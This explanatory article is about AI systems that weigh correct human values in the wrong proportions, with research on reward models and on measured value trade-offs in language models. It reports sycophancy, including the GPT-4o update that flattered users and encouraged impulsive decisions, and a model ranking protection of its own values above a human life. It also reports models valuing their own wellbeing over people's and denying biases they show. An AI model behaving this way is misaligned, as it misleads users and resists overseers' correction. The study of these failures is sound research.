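# AI systems that learn the right human values in the wrong proportions

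## What it means to have the right values in the wrong proportions

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can accurately represent everything that people care about and still choose badly, because it gives up too much of one thing to get another. People who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what humans want, often discuss cruder failures, such as a system that has an alien goal or misreads an instruction. Wrong proportions are harder to notice because the system values the same things people do. Informed people still disagree widely about how much damage such a system would do if it had real power over events.

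### Objectives and weights

An *objective* is what a system tries to bring about. It often helps to write it as a function that scores possible outcomes. Most objectives worth discussing have several *components*, such as happiness, freedom or novelty. Each component has a *weight*, which sets how much it counts against the others. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum, found by multiplying the amount of each component by its weight and adding the results. Doubling every weight doubles every score without changing how outcomes rank, so only the ratios between weights matter. These ratios determine how much of one component makes up for losing some of another.

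Take a carer who looks after Ruth, an old woman who lives at home and likes to walk to the shops. Suppose that two things matter, her safety and her freedom, and that a point of one is worth a point of the other. The carer understands both well but gives safety ten times the weight it should have, and so will trade away up to ten points of Ruth's freedom for one point of safety.

| Arrangement | Safety | Freedom | Score at the right weights | Carer's score (safety × 10) | Score with freedom left out |
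|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth walks to the shops alone | 60 | 90 | 150 | 690 | 60 |
| Ruth walks with a companion | 80 | 80 | 160 | 880 | 80 |
| Ruth may use the garden only | 90 | 40 | 130 | 940 | 90 |
| Ruth stays behind a locked door | 93 | 0 | 93 | 930 | 93 |

With the right weights, the companion is the best option. The carer keeps Ruth in the garden instead, despite having no false beliefs about her. But a wrong weight doesn't always lead to a wrong choice, because a carer who overrated safety by less than a factor of four would still have picked the companion.

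An objective doesn't have to be a sum. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of what an imperfect training process can miss, allows any continuous function that increases whenever one component increases and the others stay the same. The rate of exchange between components can then depend on how much of each there already is. Ruth's first hour outdoors may be worth a good deal of risk and her sixth hardly any, a pattern known as diminishing returns. "The weight" of freedom then means its rate of exchange at particular amounts.

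### Four ways to get an objective wrong

The carer's error is *misweighting*, in which all the components are present and correctly understood but have the wrong weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) use the word in the same sense in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, for which they trained systems on deliberately faulty objectives. Cross and colleagues call a misweighted objective a "tradeoff proxy". In their example, people value 2*a* + *b* while the system values *a* + 2*b*. People would give up two units of *b* for one of *a*, and the system would give up two units of *a* for one of *b*, so their exchange rates differ by a factor of four.

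*Omission* means that one component has a weight of zero and the rest have the right weights. For example, a carer who places no value on Ruth's freedom locks the door.

With a *wrong concept*, the learner misunderstands one of the values itself. A carer who makes this mistake thinks that safety means a blank accident book, and so stops recording accidents. Pan and colleagues give a traffic example, in which a planner who wants to reduce congestion aims for high average speed when the goal was short journeys.

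A *sign error* makes a component count in the opposite direction, so the carer seeks out danger and steers Ruth towards the busiest road.

Published labels do not match these four exactly. Pan and colleagues have no separate category for omission. They class a simulated pandemic policy that ignores political cost as an "ontological" error, along with conceptual confusions. They also list errors of scope, such as when a city measures traffic speed only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. This looks like an omission limited to one area.

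Sign errors do happen. During the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the penalty that normally keeps a model's text close to natural language. Because both signs were reversed, the text stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The paper describes the result as "maximally bad output". In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), extra training on 1,000 harmful comparisons from one domain inverted the preferences of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers, in seven other domains.

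Misweighting is harder to notice than a fault like the one of 2019, which is obvious once somebody looks. The carer would sincerely say that freedom matters, and acts faultlessly when freedom and safety do not conflict. The error appears only when they do conflict and the wrong weights change the choice. A better understanding of what people mean, the usual cure for a wrong concept, does not help a carer who already understands. Misweighting therefore needs its own analysis.

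Omitting a value is the extreme case of misweighting it, in which its weight falls to zero. Suppose the weight of safety stays at one while the weight of freedom shrinks. At a tenth, Ruth gets the garden. Below about a thirteenth, the carer locks the door, as a carer with no regard for freedom would. But any weight on freedom, however small, still makes some difference. Given two equally safe rooms, a carer who values freedom at a millionth will choose the one with a window that opens, while a carer who values it at zero has no reason to. Cross and colleagues point out that, in general, a system with a tradeoff proxy heads for the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no component can rise without another falling. A system that lacks a component is not guaranteed to do so. This is little reassurance, because all four of Ruth's arrangements lie on the frontier, including the locked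 door.

### Where a machine gets its objective

Call what people value, with the right weights, the *true objective*, and what a trained system pursues its *learned objective*. For a present-day language model nobody types in a list of weights. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic method in three steps:

1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's requests.
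2. People compare the model's answers, and developers train a reward model on those comparisons, so that it returns a higher number for the kind of answer people preferred.
3. Developers apply reinforcement learning: the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

Training with a reward model is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. But according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, reward models still provide some of the supervision for most modern language models.

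A language model learns how much weight to give each value from raters' comparisons between answers. A rater who prefers a blunt, accurate answer to a kind, vague one has implicitly weighed kindness against accuracy, and the reward model is trained on thousands of such judgments to give each answer a single score. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". The reward model may get people's weights wrong, and the language model may also come out of training with tendencies that differ from what the reward model scored.

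An AI system may also contain no tidy formula for what it values. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects the first artificial minds to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no cleanly separate goal. For such a system, "learned objective" is shorthand for the trade-offs it tends to make.

Whether a wrong weight becomes noticeable depends on *optimization pressure*, which is how widely and how hard a system searches for outcomes that score high on its objective. Pan and colleagues define a similar concept, the range of strategies effectively available to a system. More training, a larger model, finer control over actions and better observations all widen this range.

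Cross and colleagues use a single number, *k*, for how strongly the system optimizes. At *k* = 0 the system changes nothing. As *k* grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on outcomes whose scores are the highest possible or arbitrarily close to it. One rule that behaves this way, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the starting probability of each outcome *x* by *e* to the power *k* × *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is the outcome's score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

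We can test this on Ruth's case by dividing the carer's scores by 100 and starting with equal chances for the four arrangements. At *k* = 1, the companion still has a chance of about 22%. At *k* = 10, it has about 0.2% and the garden has 73%, even though the weights are equally wrong in both cases.

### What the disagreement is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the pessimistic view in his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it are inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. For certain values, losing just one would leave the future worthless. For example, a mind with nearly every human value except boredom would replay one perfected experience for ever. He did not claim this of all values: "Not every single blow will shatter all value".

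Yudkowsky's other two examples are a mind that wants the feeling of discovery or love without the real thing, and a mind that makes real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them. All three examples omit a value entirely, so they directly concern weights of zero, and applying them to weights that are merely too low requires a further argument. Carlsmith observes that readers still tend to draw the broader lesson that strong optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a worthless outcome. He also quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky seems to endorse this lesson, saying that if an exact specification of worthwhile happiness is altered slightly, the value of what an AI makes from it drops quickly.

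Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, doubts that getting human values slightly wrong would be disastrous. *But exactly how complex and fragile* points out that the standard illustrations of the danger leave a value out entirely, whereas a machine that learned values from many examples would probably make much smaller errors. She thinks the result might still be a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one possible. Her optimism depends partly on people having time to correct the systems before they run most things.

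The theorems of Cross and colleagues partly support each side. They show that even when a system cares about every component that people care about, some ways of trading those components off can drive true value down. How far it falls depends on which combinations the world allows. But the theorems prove only that bad objectives exist, and Cross and colleagues say plainly that they have no result on how often training would produce one.

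"Worthless" also covers several outcomes that should be distinguished. An *empty future* has almost nothing good or bad in it by human standards, such as a galaxy of paperclips with no one there. In a *bleak future*, minds exist but most of what makes life worth living is missing; Ruth behind her locked door is a small-scale example. A *harmful future* contains more bad than good, making it worse than nothing. *Value is Fragile* predicts futures that are "dull" and "pointless", meaning empty or bleak. The question is which of the three, if any, weighting errors tend to produce, since a future that falls somewhat short of the best may still be very good.

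Cross and colleagues formally define an objective as catastrophic when optimizing for it takes true value to the lowest level the world permits, and as partially catastrophic when it takes true value to or below a chosen threshold. Neither definition specifies when a world is worth no more than nothing, so a "catastrophe" in this sense could be a lifeless galaxy, a galaxy full of suffering or, where even the worst option is pleasant, a mild disappointment.

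### Whose weights are the right ones?

A weight can only be wrong relative to some standard, and people disagree about the standard, even in small matters such as which summary of a text is best. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, pairs of raters who each picked the best of four summaries agreed 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Two of the researchers, judging the same kind of task, agreed 61% of the time. Haste surely caused some of the raters' disagreement, but it probably doesn't explain the researchers' own. They attributed the disagreement to the task itself, which requires a judge to weigh accuracy against coverage, grammar and other qualities.

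One possible standard is a person's considered values, the weights they would endorse after long reflection. This standard is definite, at least in principle, but it differs from person to person unless reflection makes their values converge, a hope Carlsmith calls convenient and so far undefended. Some of his friends would be content with a perfect experience repeated without end, so by their weights the future without boredom is not a disaster.

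The right proportions could also be a compromise among people. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal companion to the paper by Cross and colleagues, suggests treating each person's whole set of values as one component. Each weight then belongs to a person, and a misweighted system might give some people a tenth of the weight they are due. This handles disagreement fairly naturally, but someone still has to decide how much weight each person is due.

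The third is a moral truth that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. If such a truth exists, all of humanity may have the weights wrong, and a system with different weights might be an improvement. Yudkowsky answers in *Value is Fragile* that any criterion of improvement would have to come from human brains.

Much of the subject does not depend on whose values are taken as the true ones. Cross and colleagues compare two objectives, and their mathematics works the same way whoever supplies the true one. A galaxy of paperclips is empty by nearly any standard people hold. But the choice does affect how futures are classified. Whether endless repeated bliss is bleak or splendid depends on the weight given to novelty, and whether a future with great happiness and some agony is harmful depends on the weight given to suffering. Even the badness of an empty future is open to dispute. Carlsmith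 contrasts classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care above all about preventing suffering. At the extremes, he writes, classical utilitarians seek bliss and negative utilitarians seek nothingness.

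## How training produces wrong weights, and what has been measured in language models

Training can give a language model the wrong weights even if every rater answers sincerely and the code works correctly. Much of the problem is that each comparison used in training records which of two answers a rater chose, but not why or how much the choice mattered.

### What comparisons leave undecided

Reward models typically rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula that turns a gap in score into a probability. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, used it to work out what a reward model learns when its data omit something that swayed the raters. If *u*(*a*) is the score of answer *a*, and exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, the formula is:

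P(*a* beats *b*) = exp(*u*(*a*)) ÷ [exp(*u*(*a*)) + exp(*u*(*b*))]

An answer's predicted chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer wins half the time. The higher-scoring answer wins 88% of the time with a gap of 2 and 98% with a gap of 4. Training adjusts the scores until these percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

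Now suppose that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its honesty and its kindness. Raters compare careful answers with careless ones, and each careful answer is one point more honest and one point kinder. If raters choose the careful answer 88% of the time, the gap between the two scores must be 2, so the two weights must add up to 2. The comparisons put no other constraint on the weights. The table lists four pairs of weights that fit equally well. Its last column applies each pair to a choice between a hard truth and a comforting falsehood that is one point kinder and one point less honest.

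| Weight on honesty | Weight on kindness | Careful answer beats careless one | Hard truth beats comforting falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 88% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 88% | 14% |
| 3 | −1 | 88% | 98% |

The last row has a sign error but still fits the data perfectly, so more comparisons of the same kind would not help correct the weights.

Real datasets contain some conflicts between values, but a handful of conflicts gives only a rough estimate of how much each value counts. Suppose honesty and kindness conflict in only ten of 1,000 comparisons, and raters split evenly on those ten. The best estimate is then that the two values count equally, but by the usual statistical standard (a 95% interval), the data are also compatible with honesty counting anywhere from about a quarter as much as kindness to about four times as much.

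Where the data don't determine the weights, some technical detail of the training does. Many training procedures penalise large weights, for example. A penalty on the squares of the weights would select the top row of the table, because splitting the total of 2 evenly gives the smallest sum of squares. Those weights are correct only if people value honesty and kindness equally.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran into a mild version of this problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They estimated how much raters cared about 23 features of an answer, including agreement with views the user had stated and agreement with views the user had only implied. The estimates for these two were harder to separate than those for any other pair, so the researchers judged the separate figures unreliable and reported a combined effect. They started with a list of named features,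 whereas a reward model has to learn its own from raw text, so a wider range of weightings can fit the data.

### The weights that raters bring

Developers could narrow the range by collecting more comparisons in which values conflict. But a rater's own habits matter most in those comparisons, and raters reward some things they might not defend on reflection.

The main evidence for this comes from the same study, by a group mostly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on the 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to predict the raters' choices, and the fitted weights are, in effect, the raters' own. The weighted sum correctly predicted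 71.3% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fit, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model that Anthropic had trained on the same data.

In every version of the analysis, agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points. So raters wanted the assistant to tell the truth and, to a similar degree, to agree with the user. A model that learns from such choices gives agreement its own weight, even though agreement is at most a means to a helpful answer. The result is *sycophancy*, the habit of seeking approval at the expense of accuracy.

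Some of this preference for agreement comes from factual mistakes rather than misweighting. For each of 266 common misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues also paired answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed persuasively. Crowd workers without internet access usually chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to spot. A worker who is fooled by a persuasive falsehood may care about truth as much as she should. Her error is factual, and the reward model learns something closer to a wrong concept from it, treating convincing text as true. The regression can't separate the two cases, because a rater who likes agreement and a rater who mistakes it for accuracy make the same choices.

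The reward model behind Claude 2 had learned both. It scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model still scored the falsehood higher for nearly half of the hardest misconceptions. But raters and reward models can't be the only cause, because the model that became Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began. Its earlier training on ordinary text and example answers had probably contributed. Some kinds of sycophancy then increased during reinforcement learning.

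Those models are long out of date, but the pattern has persisted in later ones. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a review of the later literature, covers work by Cheng and colleagues on interpersonal advice. They found that AI systems approve of users' actions more often than human advisers do, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. The comparison with humans matters because a supportive answer isn't in itself evidence of a wrong weight. People value support too, and the question is how much candour they would give up for it.

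### Pooling people who disagree

The calculations so far treat the raters as one person. Suppose instead that 60% of them put honesty first whenever it conflicts with kindness, and 40% put kindness first. On the easy comparisons they choose the careful answer 88% of the time, as before. They now choose the honest answer in 60% of the conflicts, and the best-fitting weights are about 1.2 for honesty and 0.8 for kindness. The reward model therefore trades the two values at a rate of three to two, even though every rater always puts one of them first when they conflict.

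This compromise reflects how many people are on each side but ignores how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students on low incomes. If 80% of users are well off and lose one point from seeing the information, while the other 20% gain twenty points, mentioning the grant is worth an average of 3.2 points per user. Yet 80% of the comparisons go against mentioning it, so the reward model gives the answer that does so the lower score. This would happen even if the other 20% gained two thousand points.

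Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing fact, here the user's income, *hidden context*. They prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against all the alternatives. Borda count is also a voting rule, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that it can fail to choose an option that would beat every other option head to head.

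For example, five raters might rank a blunt answer, a tactful one and a flattering one from best to worst. Three rank them blunt, tactful, flattering, and the other two rank them tactful, flattering, blunt.

| Answer | Wins against blunt | Wins against tactful | Wins against flattering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Tactful | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Flattering | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

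The blunt answer beats each of the other two in one-to-one comparisons, but the reward model gives the tactful answer the highest score. Without the flattering answer in the pool, the blunt answer comes out ahead of the tactful one, 60% to 40%. The reward model's ranking of those two therefore depends on the flattering answer, which no rater put first. Perhaps the tactful answer deserved to win, since no rater put it last. Even so, the weight that the model appears to give kindness depends partly on which other answers were in the pool, and that has nothing to do with anyone's values.

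The theorem assumes unlimited data and a fixed list of answers, with every pair equally likely to come up. Real reward models have to generalise to answers that nobody has rated, so their rankings will match the Borda count less closely. Pooling is harmless if disagreement among raters acts like random noise of the same kind for every answer, because the reward model then ranks answers by their average value. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because the disagreement is concentrated on one answer. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

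They also tested a real dataset with a different kind of hidden context. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of Anthropic's comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the training data didn't label which comparisons were which. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then tested all three on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

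| Reward model trained on | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on which answer is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The harmlessness model judged helpfulness no better than guessing, which would score 50%. The combined model scored in between on both measures. The weight it gives helpfulness relative to harm resulted from merging two datasets, and no rater was asked what that weight should be. The researchers reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, with little loss of helpfulness, by training a reward model to give each answer a range of scores and then judging the answer by the bottom of its range. When the two datasets support different scores for an answer, its range is wide, so it is rated poorly.

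### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also set weights by hand. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in which weights set this way were wrong. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer with several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The company writes that these signals "and their relative weighting" shape the finished model's behavior.

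OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. It combined several changes, including an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Adding a signal can have this effect even if the primary signal's own weight stays the same. Suppose the primary signal takes two points off a flattering answer and the clicks add one. The answer loses a point overall if the two signals count equally, but gains a point if the clicks count three times as much.

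The model flattered users and, more seriously, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI watched the early reactions for two days. Late on Sunday, April 27, it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

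OpenAI's automatic tests of the update had given good results, as had a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update because the users had responded well. The trial relied on measures of approval, such as thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side preferences, and a model that overvalues approval will do well on these. It therefore had the same bias as the signal it was supposed to check.

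This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own failure. The company has not published the weights, and since each change had looked beneficial alone, outsiders can't tell how much the clicks contributed. In a shorter statement from the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. The episode is still a plausible real case of accidental misweighting, unlike the faulty objectives that Pan and colleagues built on purpose. User approval is a reasonable thing to count, and nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI had dropped accuracy or safety from the objective.

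The error was also easy to fix, because it was visible within days and the old model was still available. Katja Grace's optimism about slightly wrong values depends on people having similar chances to correct errors. A subtler error might have remained, since OpenAI had no measurement that would have caught it.

### Exchange rates between lives

One way to look for wrong weights is to ask a model to choose between options many times and infer the weights from its choices. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a pet parrot" to changes in the legal rights of AIs. Each question described two events and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only permitted replies. The researchers asked every question with the events in both orders and counted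 the answers. A model's "preference" here means only how often it picks one option over the other.

From these counts they estimated a utility for each event. They assumed that the utility varies a little from one question to the next, along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that event *x* beats event *y* is then:

P(*x* beats *y*) = Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) ÷ √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)]

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the mean for *x* is higher than the mean for *y* by one unit of their combined spread, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce all the choices. No set of utilities could capture a model's choices if it preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Such cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of cases for the largest models, and the fit improved with model size.

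To get exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues varied the quantities, for example the number of people saved in a given country. They fitted a curve to the results for each country, with its own values of *a* and *b*:

*U*(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Setting two of these curves equal shows how many lives in one country the model values as much as one life in another. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, a follow-up by the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, cites a ratio from the same study of roughly twenty American lives to one Nigerian life, with Nigerians ranked highest and Americans lowest. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny favouring any nation when asked directly.

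These look like clear cases of misweighting. The model has the concept of death and rates every death as bad, but it gives some deaths far more weight than others, and few people would defend a ratio of ten to one.

The size of the ratio should be interpreted with care, though, because the logarithm makes it very sensitive to *a*, the slope of the curve. Suppose two countries share a slope of 0.2 and the combined spread is one. A model that chose one Japanese life over one American life in 68% of trials would then have an exchange rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life. With a slope of 1 and the same 68%, the rate would be about 1.6 to one. A large ratio can therefore come from a moderate preference between nations combined with a weak response to the number of lives. The weak response may be the worse fault, since a model with a slope of 0.2 hardly distinguishes one death from ten.

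Larger models also had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the text the models were first trained on overlaps heavily. If so, some wrong weights are in place before raters start comparing answers.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

A language model's answers to questions about values can depend on trivial details. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (*Randomness, Not Representation*, 2025) examined the use of social-science surveys to decide which culture's values a model shares. They tested whether the results are stable when the test's design changes, whether a match on a few issues predicts a match on others, and whether a prompt can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They concluded that the survey approach has serious limitations and needs systematic robustness checks.

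The order of the answer options alone can change which values a model appears to hold. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers trained three language models on different mixtures of opinionated text and measured how the models' agreement with a set of statements shifted. Reversing the answer options usually reversed the direction of the shift, so the same training seemed to push a model towards a view or away from it depending on the order of the options. The language of the prompt also matters. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports tests of how much money a model would accept on a user's behalf in return for an inconvenience. Using a language other than English nearly always raised the price, in some cases a hundredfold. Llama accepted less than €10 in English but refused anything under €1,000 in Chinese.

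Mazeika and colleagues had guarded against some of this by averaging over both orders of the options. The coherence they found also held when they translated the prompts into seven languages, reworded them or added irrelevant text at the start, so a serious objection has to rest on more than wording.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the task surrounding a question can affect the model's choice. They repeated the experiment on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 50 events and 122,500 choices per model. The model either faced the question on its own or had to choose while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video blog script. It could also reason briefly before answering.

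The broad order of the events barely changed between tasks. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in different tasks. But 61% of events changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks, and the exchange rates varied much more. For the median pair of events, the highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 3.68 times. When that model was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values or code above preventing one death in the region. It did the same for two regions in the video blog task and for none in the other three tasks.

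Some of the larger swings that Trhlik and colleagues report are probably artefacts. They define an exchange rate as one event's utility divided by another's, with "no change" fixed at zero, so the ratio becomes very large whenever the second event is nearly neutral. That would help to explain why a tenth of pairs shifted by a factor of about 22 or more. The median is less affected by this problem. Their rate also differs from the one Mazeika and colleagues used, which compares numbers of lives, so the ten-to-one figure cannot simply be multiplied or divided by 2.47. The experiment still undermines the idea that a model has a single exchange rate, because the bare question is itself only one setting, and it often produced unusual answers.

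*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested a more basic kind of coherence. If a model would rather give Ruth a garden than a new television, it should still choose the garden when the garden is bigger and has a gate to the street. The researchers took 100 statements from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with each of 30 unrelated statements 20 times. A coherent model should choose the more attractive versions at least as often as the less attractive ones.

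On average across 16 model configurations, this happened in only 59.5% of the series. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80.1% with reasoning on, while GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% without reasoning and 58.6% with it. Yet when shown two versions of the same statement side by side, the models chose the better one 97% of the time. They could tell which garden was better, but did not reliably apply that knowledge when comparing a garden with the television.

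A series fails if a model slips in just one more trial out of 20 at a higher step, so even a sensible but slightly erratic judge would sometimes fail this test. But a model passes if its win rate never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had noticeably flat curves, so its high score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. Bigger models were not consistently more coherent, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues had found with their own measures.

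The results also varied with the value at stake. With reasoning on, the models were coherent in 89% of the series about life and species but in only 39% of those about personal freedom. If adding freedom to an option does not reliably make a model more likely to choose it, the model has no definite weight on freedom that could be right or wrong. Its trade-offs are unpredictable, which may be worse for anyone relying on it than a consistent but wrong weight.

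The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies the forced-choice method to newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. It ranks prominent people, companies and countries by, for instance, whose growing influence a model prefers. These rankings show which of two countries a model favours and how consistently, but not how much of anything it would give up for the favourite. The Center also runs the models with their reasoning disabled and discards refusals. Both choices could affect the results, given how much reasoning changed the answers in Ajayi and colleagues' experiments.

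### Dilemmas as a test of priorities

Questions that weigh ten deaths in one place against one in another are unlike what people ask a chatbot. Other researchers have used everyday dilemmas in which two values conflict. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) takes dilemmas from Reddit communities and sorts the values at stake into four broad categories, including "Security & Stability" and "Benevolence & Connection". It measures one value's *winning rate* against another, which is the proportion of dilemmas involving both in which the model sides with the first. A value's overall score is the average of its winning rates against the other three, and it can also be calculated for a single community.

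A value's winning rate shows how often a model puts it first, but not how much weight the model gives it. Suppose a model chooses safety over freedom in eight dilemmas out of ten. It may overrate safety, or the dilemmas may mostly offer a lot of safety for a little freedom, in which case eight out of ten could be right. In Ruth's case, a carer with the right weights and one who overrates safety threefold make the same choice, so their winning rates would be identical. To tell them apart, a test has to vary the stakes until the choice changes, as Mazeika and colleagues did with numbers of lives.

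Measuring wrong weights also requires a human benchmark, which some of the less sophisticated studies have. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) compares people and six language models on everyday tasks such as deciding how much to tip in a restaurant. All the models tipped well below the American norm of 20%, even when the prompt specified the United States. On multiple-choice tasks, the models' selections changed substantially with the order of the options, as critics of value surveys would expect. But no order produced choices like those of the human participants, so the results rule out a match with people despite this instability.

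### From written choices to conduct

Every result on exchange rates comes from a model choosing between descriptions, with nothing depending on its choice. Economists separate *stated preferences*, what someone claims to want, from *revealed preferences*, what they choose when the choice has consequences. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured the stated kind. They came closer to measuring conduct when they asked open questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, and checked whether the reply matched the option with the highest utility, though the replies were still only text. For the largest models, the reply matched a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but the utilities still failed to predict nearly 40% of the replies.

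None of these experiments tested an AI system running a hospital budget or a company. Since a school essay is enough to change how Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks a human death, its answers to bare questions are weak evidence about how it would allocate intensive-care beds. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether the model's priorities had shifted or only its guess about what the user expected to read. The difference matters little for the essay, but it could matter a great deal in a system that acted for months with nobody reading its output.

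A very powerful system could also bring about outcomes that no questionnaire has included, such as a world with near-perfect safety and almost no freedom. The fitted curves cover only the quantities that the researchers asked about, and the dilemmas come from ordinary life, where most options are moderate and a poor exchange rate usually does little harm. Whether the system would choose such an outcome depends on its exchange rates at those extremes, which nobody has measured, and on how hard it searches.

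## What optimization does with a wrong weight

The loss of value from the same wrong weight can range from negligible to nearly total. Much depends on how quickly additional units of a good become less valuable, and on how far the system searches beyond the options people had in mind when they trained it.

### One budget, two goods

Suppose Ruth's family has a budget of 1 unit to divide between nursing and outings. Nursing has a true weight of 0.6 and outings 0.4. The family lets an AI system choose the split that scores highest on its learned objective. Three faulty versions of this system have different weights. The first has swapped the true weights, the second has learned 0.99 for nursing and 0.01 for outings, and the third has learned 1 and 0, so it omits outings altogether.

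With *linear returns*, every pound spent on a good adds as much value as the one before. If nursing gets a share *x* of the budget, the true value is 0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*). Moving a pound to the good with the higher weight always raises the score, so the system spends everything on that good. With the right weights, it spends the whole budget on nursing, for a value of 0.6. With swapped weights, it spends everything on outings, for a value of 0.4, or 67% of the best. The other two versions lose nothing, because nursing still has the top weight. Only the order of the weights matters, so learned weights of 0.49 for nursing and 0.51 for outings do as much harm as 0.01 and 0.99.

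With *square-root returns*, a good has to receive four times the money to yield twice the value. Write *w*₁ and *w*₂ for the true weights, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ for the learned ones. An extra pound on a good with learned weight *v* and budget share *x* adds *v* ÷ 2√*x* to the score. The system shifts money until this figure is the same for both goods, which makes √*x* proportional to *v*. Nursing therefore gets 69% of the budget under the right weights and 31% under the swapped ones. Putting these shares into the true objective and dividing by the best achievable value gives:

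share of value kept = (*w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂) ÷ [√(*w*₁² + *w*₂²) × √(*v*₁² + *v*₂²)]

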